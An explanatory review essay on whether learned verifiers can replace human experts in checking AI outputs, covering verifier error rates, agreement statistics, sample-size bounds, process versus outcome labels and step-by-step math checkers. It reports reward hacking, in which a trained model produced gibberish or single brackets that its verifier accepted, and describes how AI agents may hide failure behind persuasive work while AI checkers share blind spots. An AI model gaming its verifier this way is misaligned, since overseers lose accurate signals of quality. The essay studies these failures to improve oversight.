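# Can learned verifiers replace human experts in checking AI outputs, and which checks resist automation?

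## What a verifier does and what replacing an expert would mean

A verifier is anything that judges whether a piece of work is acceptable. A teacher marking exam scripts is a verifier, and so is a compiler, which rejects programs that break the rules of their language. In artificial intelligence, the work is usually the output of a language model: a solution to a problem, a program, a diagnosis or a research plan. Models produce these faster than qualified people can read them, so developers have trained other models to check them. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how people have moved from judging each output separately to putting their judgement into an evaluator that developers can reuse on any number of outputs. They add that the scores of these learned evaluators remain proxies for what people wanted. It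 is still an open question how good the proxy has to be before the expert can stop checking, and for which kinds of work.

### Programs, people and models

The simplest verifiers are fixed programs that compare a final answer with a known one, run code against a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. They are cheap to run and return the same result every time, but they check only the criteria somebody has specified. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a text-matching checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody meant to pose.

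People can judge work that no program can parse, and can notice when a question is badly posed. They are also slow, and they disagree even on easy material. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in machine-written solutions to primary-school arithmetic problems. They then discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the rest or the problems were ambiguous.

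A learned verifier is a model that developers have trained or instructed to judge outputs. Some verifiers return one number for the whole output, such as the probability that a solution is correct, while a process reward model gives a score after each step of a solution. A critic model describes the faults it finds so that a person or another model can act on them. A "generative" verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas a "discriminative" one gives the verdict directly. Verifiers can also be trained on written criticism. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a separate model extracts a list of key points from each human critique, and a verifier learns to grade machine-written critiques point by point.

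A rubric grader marks an output against a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula, which adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication, and minus 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that tells the patient to seek urgent care, doesn't ask about medication and recommends the unsafe dose scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. Some criteria don't need a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a small program to check criteria with a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, and uses a model only for the "fuzzy" ones.

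### Training one, and the two uses

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method for training a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a model to solve school word problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. Where no answer key exists, developers often ask people to pick the better of two outputs instead. They usually assume that the chance of preferring one output rises smoothly with the gap in quality between the two (the Bradley–Terry model), and train a model to produce the scores that best fit people's choices.

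Developers use the finished verifier in two ways, the first of which is to select the best of many answers. Cobbe and colleagues had the solver write 100 answers to a new problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. Selection helps when a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference often called the generation-verification gap. But with the smaller of their models, accuracy rose only until the pool reached 400 answers, then began to fall. The researchers' explanation is that a large enough pool is likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

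The other use is training, where the verifier's score serves as a reward and the verifier is called a reward model. The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, the verifier scores each, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training repeats this cycle many times, so whatever the verifier scores highly becomes more common, whether or not it is good.

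### Two meanings of "outcome"

Machine-learning papers contrast "process supervision" with "outcome supervision", but the word "outcome" misleads readers from other fields. For Uesato and colleagues, the outcome label records whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer. This "answer-key check", to use a plainer name, is instant because the reference answer is already in the dataset before the model responds.

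Outcome checking in the everyday sense means waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, a finding replicates, a treatment works or a bridge stands. Process checking examines whether the steps behind a result are valid, the method is standard and the argument has no gaps. An answer-key check, which compares an answer with one already known, does neither. It can pass work that a process check would fail, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "correct" training solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning. Success with "outcome supervision" in mathematics also doesn't show that a model can learn to judge treatments or business plans, where the answer may take years to arrive.

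### What an error rate hides

A verifier can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong output (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Many papers report recall, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

Programs that match answers tend to reject too many correct ones, while models tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a common set of mathematics problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model in their review that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a verifier checks and who built it matter more than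 its type.

Even accurate error rates can mislead, because the reliability of a checker's approval also depends on how many of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it accepts 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the questions are harder and 800 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same checker accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

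Real checkers do worse than this on hard tasks because their error rates change too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, without showing them the reference answers. The verifiers recognised correct answers less often as the problems got harder. They also missed more errors as the model writing the answers got stronger, because a strong model's mistakes look more like sound work. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall in the share of wrong answers caught from 68% to 17% as the answering model improved. If the checker caught only 17% of the wrong answers in the hard batch above, with everything else unchanged, it would accept 844 answers, of which 664 (79%) would be wrong, barely below the 80% in the unchecked batch.

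Studies that compare a verifier with human graders usually report raw agreement, which overstates how well the verifier tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the easy batch, where 80% of the outputs are correct, a grader who approves everything agrees with the truth 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have.

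κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The approve-everything grader scores 0. The 90% checker scores about 0.72 against the truth on both the easy and the hard batch, although the share of errors among accepted answers is more than ten times as high in the hard batch. So a hospital or a law firm can't tell from a kappa, however high, how far it can trust the work that gets through.

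### Three standards for "replace"

Claims that a model can replace an expert checker vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the verifier agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this claim into a statistical test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The tester leaves out each person in turn and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the remaining people's labels. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people by a statistically significant margin. The tester may also give the model a small advantage in the comparison, since human labour costs more.

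Models have passed this test. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, a panel of model judges beat all three legal experts with no allowance in its favor; against one of them, it came closer to the other two experts' marks on 36 of 50 answers. But the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.49 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal activity of language models, the model also passed on a task where the human annotators had a mean kappa of 0.29 with one another and the model had 0.44 with them. Matching people is a weak standard when they barely agree with one another. Agreement was much higher in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where OpenAI's GPT-4o and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.93. Their task was to decide whether a response matched a given answer,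 which leaves much less room for disagreement.

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that one model gave the same verdict on 97.2% of rubric criteria over eight runs, but a grader with a fixed misconception could be just as consistent.

It is harder to show that the verdicts are correct. Experts can share a mistake, and a verifier that learned from their grades will probably repeat it. A verifier that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right. Telling these cases apart requires an outside anchor, meaning a source of labels that does not depend on the verifier's verdicts, such as an answer key, a proof checker or an event. Plesner and colleagues distinguish an unattainable "oracle", which is always right, from the "golden" verifiers they used as a reference, three leading commercial models. They warn that agreement with the golden verifiers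 does not establish correctness. Two human reviewers checked 50 of one golden model's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Adding more model judges helps less than one would hope because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

An answer key makes the measurement possible but doesn't make the verifier accurate. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 advanced science questions with reference answers and had experts label whether each model response matched. In one setting, the best specialised verifier was right 91% of the time but accepted only 85% of the correct responses. A small general-purpose model accepted 94% of the correct responses but was right 84% of the time overall. Keys also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate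 that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of judgements on mathematical steps.

The most demanding standard for a verifier is that its verdicts stay accurate after a model has been trained to satisfy them. The danger is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On fixed test data, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it to train a model. After about 450 rounds, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent scores for the same outputs fell steeply. The model had learned to produce outputs such as a single bracket or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. In the same kind of run, a discriminative verifier's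 rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

The accuracy figure alone would not have predicted this, because the harm from an error depends mostly on whether the model in training can learn to trigger it. Random errors do limited damage. In the simplest analysis, they multiply the learning signal by 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate), so the 90% checker above would keep 80% of it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model, however, collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

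More human data raises the limit, but slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model is optimized harder against a learned reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far training has moved the optimized model from its starting point. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, ignoring constants, which would take a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, so the exact curve for people may differ.

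The most accurate verifier is not always the best one to train with. Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of verifiers, and the ones that agreed best with the golden models did not reliably give the best results. One inexpensive verifier came within about a point, on average, of the best available choice while cutting the estimated grading cost by 98.8%. But an 8-billion-parameter model that served as its own grader performed worse after training than before, even though it agreed fairly well with the golden models. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to a verifier's usefulness in training, which it can overstate or understate. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to measure a verifier's errors on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and to report an independent score alongside the reward.

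## The argument that reasoning can be checked by machine but slow outcomes cannot

A learned verifier imitates judgements that somebody has already made, so it can learn only what its developers have labels for. A doctor can say today whether a treatment plan follows accepted practice, but nobody can say today whether the patient will be alive in five years. That difference underlies an argument about which expert checks a model can take over:

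1. A model can learn to make a judgement if its developers have enough examples with the right judgement attached.
2. Experts can judge the process behind a piece of work as soon as they have read it, so they can produce process labels in quantity.
3. In a slow-feedback domain, where the truth about a piece of work arrives months or years after somebody finishes it, outcome labels are few and old.
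4. Work can follow a sound process and still turn out badly, so process labels cannot stand in for outcome labels.

**Conclusion:** developers can train models to take over process checking from experts, but they cannot easily train them to check outcomes in slow-feedback domains.

### Where the argument comes from

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve a final result. Ought wrote that gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for multi-year forecasts, policy and institutional planning. People already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space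 Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, although they had not watched similar telescopes succeed.

Ought concluded from this that if people can break a ten-year question into short tasks that make sense on their own, a model can learn those tasks from human feedback and so help answer the long question. In one of Ought's own examples, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from the returns on past decisions, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that looked good to a well-equipped human supervisor beforehand. The drawback is that the process-based adviser would also pick up the supervisor's mistakes.

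Ought also doubted that the process-based approach would win. Training a whole system end to end can almost always improve whichever metric its developers track, and systems trained that way had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's post expected anyone running a process-based system to face strong pressure to train it end to end. When the real outcome is ten years away, developers can only track a proxy for it.

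*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable. A ten-year plan lacks several of them, and a learned verifier that scores the plan's reasoning would supply only some of the missing ones.

| Wei's property | Maths problem with an answer key | Process score for a ten-year plan | Waiting for the plan's result |
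|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since experts disagree | Mostly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only by carrying out many plans |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, if the key is right | Unknown until results arrive | Partly, since luck affects results |
| The check can rank solutions | Only by averaging many pass-or-fail results | Yes | Yes |

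Wei points out that anybody can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. His evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has since solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Few people have therefore measured progress on tasks that are hard to check, so the benchmark record is weak evidence about them.

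Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat delay as a cost. In their model, the cost for a person to verify a task is

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's stock of experience and t is the time until the truth comes out, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. By this formula, a plan that resolves in five years costs 60 times as much to verify as one that resolves in a month, even if both take an hour to read. The reason is that somebody remains answerable for an undetected error throughout the wait. The cost of producing work by machine falls as computing power grows, while human time and experience limit how much anybody can check. Only machine work that people can afford to verify adds to useful output in the model, so human capacity to verify becomes the limit on growth. The economists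 describe most fields with long feedback, including corporate strategy and venture capital, as "economically unverifiable".

These results come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that cost rises in proportion to delay, although a reviewer whom nobody holds liable would charge only for the reading. The second is that once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, it counts as machine execution, not verification. Human verification then remains scarce partly because Catalini and colleagues use the term only for what machines can't yet measure.

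### What labelled reasoning can teach

The idea that a model can learn a judgement from enough examples has a precise mathematical form. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study a verifier that reads a solution one step at a time and reports the first faulty step. It learns from a random sample of solutions, each labelled either as correct or with the position of its first fault. Suppose the learner has to choose among H candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate's error rate on new solutions from the same source will be at most ε, provided the sample contains at least

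m = (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate of ε or more gets through one random example without a mistake with probability at most 1 − ε, and through m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying by H bounds the chance that any bad candidate survives. With 10²⁰ candidates and both ε and δ set at 5%, about 980 labelled solutions are enough. When the collection of candidates is infinite, a measure of its flexibility (the VC dimension) replaces ln H, and the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the solutions' length. Learning to check long arguments therefore need not take many more examples than learning to check short ones.

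The guarantee applies to solutions drawn at random from the same source as the training sample. A model that receives the verifier's feedback soon stops producing such solutions. If the feedback identifies step four as faulty, the model can rewrite that step and try again until a solution passes. Balcan and colleagues explain that the guarantee then fails because the model gets many chances to hit one of the verifier's mistakes, and because its rewritten solutions may no longer resemble the training sample. Repeated attempts alone can make a wrong acceptance likely. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of faulty solutions and a model keeps submitting faulty ones, each with an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50.

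They therefore define a stricter, "trustable" verifier, which on most problems must reject every faulty solution, however the model arrived at it. To train one, developers need a "gold standard" source that supplies all the correct solutions to each training problem, and they treat any departure from those solutions as an error. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the set of possible steps is finite, the formula above still gives the number of training problems required. If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, it can still avoid false acceptances by accepting only what every surviving candidate accepts. But the number of examples it needs can then grow in proportion to H instead of ln H, which is impractical for 10²⁰ candidates. Further assumptions about the candidates can reduce this number.

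This is a problem for open-ended professional work. Unlike a puzzle, which may have one accepted line of solution, a good policy memo could take many forms, so differing from one expert's memo is not evidence of a mistake. A trustable verifier also rejects sound reasoning that its gold standard lacks, and its guarantee still requires new problems to resemble those it was trained on.

In the mathematics, labels can record outcomes, such as whether a treatment worked, as well as process. The theory gives no reason to expect outcomes to be harder to learn than process, unless outcome labels are fewer or noisier, or new cases differ more from old ones.

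### Whether experts can recognise good work

Experts can produce process labels only if they can recognise sound work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people generally can. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that outsourcing thinking goes wrong by default when people could not have done that thinking themselves. Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this "proves way too much", since most white-collar jobs are outsourced thinking, and a buyer can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it.

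Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for some other reason: the buyer could have done the work, only needs to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. He thinks success depends mostly on standardisation and expert peers. He notes that placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. His answer supports the argument for routine professional work, where experts in the same field would write the labels, but much less for novel research, where no standard exists and the peers may know as little as the client.

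Another participant in the same discussion listed products that were hard to engineer but easy for outsiders to judge, among them the iPhone, the moon landing and the mRNA vaccines. In each case people could see the result soon after the work was finished, or after a conventional trial. Wentworth's own example was an uncle in the septic business who paid for a customer-tracking app and got a mess. A commenter said that a non-programmer can notice when software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to be a programmer to pick out a competent developer. The uncle could at least see the result, while someone who commissions a thirty-year pension plan has to rely on judging the process for most of that time.

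A short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, states the doubt formally. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. One commenter replied that a buyer doesn't have to accept every possible program and can reject any that isn't obviously all right. Another said websites do something similar when they let users write in a restricted format instead of raw HTML, which is hard to check for harmful code. Like the trustable verifier, a checker of this kind rejects good work in an unfamiliar form.

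The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues the opposite in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluation is easier than generation. He says people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* agreed that people can confirm a specific fault but noted that this doesn't show there are no others.

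Leike's example also depends on having something to check the criticism against. A programmer can run the code and see whether it breaks. If a critic model objects that a pension reform will lose public support in its eighth year, an expert can judge whether the objection is well argued, but not whether it is true.

### Counting the labels

Suppose ten experts each spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews that take two hours. Together they produce 8,000 process labels a year. Now suppose a public agency makes 200 comparable decisions a year and learns how each one turned out five years later. After ten years, the experts could have produced 80,000 process labels, while the agency would have 1,000 outcome labels, because it would know the results only of decisions made in the first five years.

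The outcome labels are also out of date. Even the newest describes a decision the agency made five years earlier, using the methods of the time. If the agency starts drafting decisions with a new model, it will see the first results in five years, when it will probably be using a different model. Hiring ten more experts would double the supply of process labels within a year, but making twice as many decisions would add no outcome labels for five years.

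The 1,000 labels exceed the 980 that the earlier example needed, but that example assumed that one of the candidate verifiers was perfect. No verifier can predict perfectly from a plan whether it will succeed, because success depends partly on luck. A textbook bound on the number of labels needed when no candidate is perfect is (2/ε²) × ln(2H/δ). For the same 10²⁰ candidates, and an error rate within five percentage points of the best candidate's, the bound is about 40,000 labels. Expert reviews are noisy too, but the ten experts could write 40,000 of them in five years. The agency would need 200 years of decisions to get as many labels, and more if one recession can make many of its plans fail at once. The bound is cautious, and real models often learn from fewer examples, but it shows how much harder noise makes it to learn from slow outcomes.

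A general language model, however, can draw on more than the agency's 1,000 cases. Its training text describes how thousands of past policies, drugs and companies fared, and it may have learned from them what tends to fail, in a way that carries over to new fields. If so, the number of labels in any one field matters much less. This is the most serious challenge to the argument's pessimism about outcomes. But it is hard to test, because a model asked to assess a 2015 merger may have seen the result in its training text. A fair test needs outcomes that were unknown when the model was trained. Questions that resolve within weeks would speed up the test, but only if skill at answering them carries over to judging plans that take a decade.

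### What a process score is worth

The claim that process labels cannot stand in for outcome labels is too strong as it stands, because a process score may predict outcomes to some degree. How useful it is depends on its correlation with the eventual results, r, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose that scores and results follow a joint bell-curve distribution, and that somebody picks the highest-scoring of N candidate plans. On average, the chosen plan's result will exceed that of a randomly picked plan by

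gain ≈ r × E(N)

standard deviations. E(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The formula holds because a plan whose score is s standard deviations above average will, on average, have a result r × s standard deviations above average.

For 16 candidates, E(N) is about 1.77. Selecting by a score with r = 0.8 then gains 1.4 standard deviations, enough to beat about 92% of unselected plans. With r = 0.2, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations, enough to beat about 64%. Generating more candidates does little to make up for a weak score. At r = 0.2, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain only to 0.65, and matching the stronger score would take several hundred billion candidates. Even so, a gain of 0.35 standard deviations could be well worthwhile if the check uses few resources and there are many decisions to make.

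In some fields r may be high because past outcomes shaped the standard process. Medical reviewers ask for randomised trials because many treatments that looked good without them later failed. Engineers understand a telescope's modules partly because they have tested such parts before. An expert who spends two hours checking a plan against these standards draws on results that took decades to collect. This objection is largely right in fields where people have seen outcomes often enough to correct their methods. It is weaker in fields where they rarely see outcomes, such as corporate strategy, and for kinds of work that did not exist when the standards formed.

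It also assumes that how good work looks will remain a sign of how good it is. Catalini and colleagues warn that in fields with slow feedback, AI agents can produce persuasive rhetoric and good quarterly figures that hide failure for years. Appearance and quality could be highly correlated in plans that people wrote but much less so in plans from a model trained to raise the score.

Measuring r requires outcome labels, though fewer than training a verifier does. If a process score correlates at 0.2 with results over 50 resolved decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the score could be worthless or quite good. Over 1,000 decisions, the interval narrows to between 0.14 and 0.26, provided the decisions are independent. The agency's ten years of records could therefore be enough to audit a process score, even if they are too few to train an outcome verifier from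 scratch.

The audit would still be incomplete, because when the agency picks one plan out of 16, it never learns how the other 15 would have turned out. Its records show how scores and results vary from one decision to another, but the formula uses the correlation between scores and results among rival plans for the same decision. The agency could begin to estimate that correlation only through an experiment, such as carrying out some lower-scoring plans at random.

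### When experts lack outcome data too

Experts who assess ten-year plans also see few results, and see them late. If their judgements correlate with outcomes at only 0.2, a model that reproduces those judgements is just as accurate. This objection defeats the argument's conclusion as people usually understand it. Where feedback is slow, a model may well be able to do what the expert reviewer does now. It can't easily learn to tell in advance which plans will work, but the expert may be unable to do that either.

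Replacing a group of experts with copies of one model could still lose something, because different people make different mistakes. If each of n judges has a correlation of r with the outcome, and any two judges have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between their average and the outcome is

r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In an invented example, five experts' judgments each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.3 with one another, and their average has a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome. If five models are individually just as good but have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, their average reaches only 0.31. Gupta and Joshi's review found that language models' errors do overlap.

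Catalini and colleagues make a more alarming version of this argument in their account of AI checking AI. In their model, a firm uses either a human check or a machine check, whichever is cheaper. The human check costs more the longer it takes for the outcome to be known. The cost of the machine check doesn't depend on that delay, and it falls as computing power grows. Tasks that were too expensive to verify therefore start to count as verified, although nobody has learned how they turned out. If the checking model misses the same errors as the model doing the work, the system drifts away from what people intended while the measured share of verified work looks stable.

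The economists only sketch this mechanism and leave the full treatment to a later version of the paper. They assume that shared errors make the drift much faster, but they don't derive this. A check with overlapping errors can still catch some mistakes, so it does harm mainly when people drop other safeguards because of it. The overlap is hardest to detect when a verifier learns from labels it produced itself.

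Besides making predictions, experts can be held responsible for the result. Catalini and colleagues argue that clients who hire an expert for long-range work pay mostly for the expert to take that responsibility, and they expect firms to sell guarantees on AI systems' work. A firm could offer such a guarantee without being able to predict well whether any single plan will succeed, but to price it, the firm would need to know how often similar plans had failed.

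## Checking mathematics step by step

School and competition mathematics problems have known answers, and a trained reader can usually judge the working quickly. If a model can learn to check reasoning in any subject, it should be able to do so in mathematics. Researchers can also train one verifier on judgements of each step and another on final answers alone, and compare how well they pick out good solutions.

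### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had people look for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the correct answer. They called the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step the trace error. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task was to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

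Two models with similar error rates on final answers differed in trace error, the share of correct answers whose solutions contain a wrong step. The first model was trained to imitate worked solutions written by people, and the second was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The first got 22.3% of the test problems wrong and the second 23.5%, but trace error was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. The trace error figures are rough because the people reading the solutions often disagreed. The second model's figure is 7.9% if both readers had to mark an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

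The researchers then trained two verifiers to score each step. The first learned to estimate whether the steps so far were correct, using solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. The second learned to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, using solutions in which every step was labeled by whether the final answer was right.

The two verifiers were surprisingly similar. The answer-trained verifier agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with answer labels, the kind it was trained on, on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When the verifiers helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem, the imitator's trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% with the answer-trained verifier and 3.5% with the one trained on human step labels. The comparison probably understates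 how much the two kinds of label differ, because the human-labelled verifier started as a copy of the answer-trained one, as 1,560 labelled solutions were too few to train it from scratch.

In this case, easily collected labels taught a model most of what it needed to check the process. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, if a sales assistant can raise reported satisfaction by manipulating customers, a verifier trained on satisfaction scores will learn to score manipulation highly.

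The verifier also helped decide which problems to leave to someone else. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest verifier scores, the error rate on the problems it did answer fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### The step checker of 2023

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the same comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more labels. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

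Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose standards slipped.

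In most of the data, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This kept the comparison with answer labels fair, because the step labels added information only when a solution was wrong, and then only the location of the first mistake.

The team mostly labeled solutions that the current verifier scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the verifier must have missed a mistake in each of them. It retrained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. But finding such solutions requires an answer key, so the method wouldn't work in a field that has to wait years for its answers.

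The finished verifier gives a probability that each step is correct. The score for a solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step scores gives a solution with ten steps at 0.98 a score of 0.82. If one of the ten falls to 0.2, the solution's score drops to 0.17. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 score 0.67, but using the lowest step score instead made almost no difference to the results.

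The researchers kept 500 problems, now known as MATH-500, out of training. The GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions to each, and the solution that the step-trained verifier ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A verifier trained on final answers did worse at every number of solutions tested, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The gap between the two verifiers grew as there were more solutions to choose from.

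Some of the MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team also used questions from recent American school exams (AP) and mathematics competitions (AMC), with 100 solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct solution.

| Exam | Questions | Verifier trained on steps | Verifier trained on answers | Most common answer |
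|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The answer-trained verifier did worse than a simple vote in all three AP subjects. The step-trained verifier did best in all three and on the competition problems, where it beat the answer-trained verifier by only four points.

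The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions and the answer-trained one had seen about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large step checker in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Labelling each whole solution right or wrong with the large checker came second, ahead of using the answer key, because the checker could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. They Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels work better because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a solution wrong teaches a verifier little unless the label also shows where the error is.

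Ought had expected end-to-end training to do better on whatever metric developers track, but here training on steps did better on final answers. However, Lightman and colleagues only used the verifier to select solutions. They did not train the solver to score well with the verifier, which would have been a much harder test.

The verifier picked out a correct simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the solver got right about once in a thousand attempts, but it also accepted a wrong solution to an easier-looking problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into Alice's. The task is to find the chance that the two bags then have the same contents. The solution gives 1/6, on the basis that five of the 30 possible sequences return the same colour. But Bob has two balls of that colour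 to choose from, so ten sequences work and the answer is 1/3. Every line of the solution sounds reasonable, so a reader has to redo the count to find the mistake.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Few research groups can pay for 800,000 human labels. Uesato and colleagues tried an early shortcut, labelling steps automatically by matching the results of intermediate calculations. With these labels, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with human labels.

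Math-Shepherd, a step checker by Wang and colleagues (2024), belongs to a family of methods that dispense with human labellers in another way. To label a step, a program cuts the solution off after it and has a model finish the problem from there many times. It then compares each ending with the answer key:

label = correct endings / attempts

If 12 of 16 attempts reach the correct answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. A cruder version marks the step as good if any attempt succeeds.

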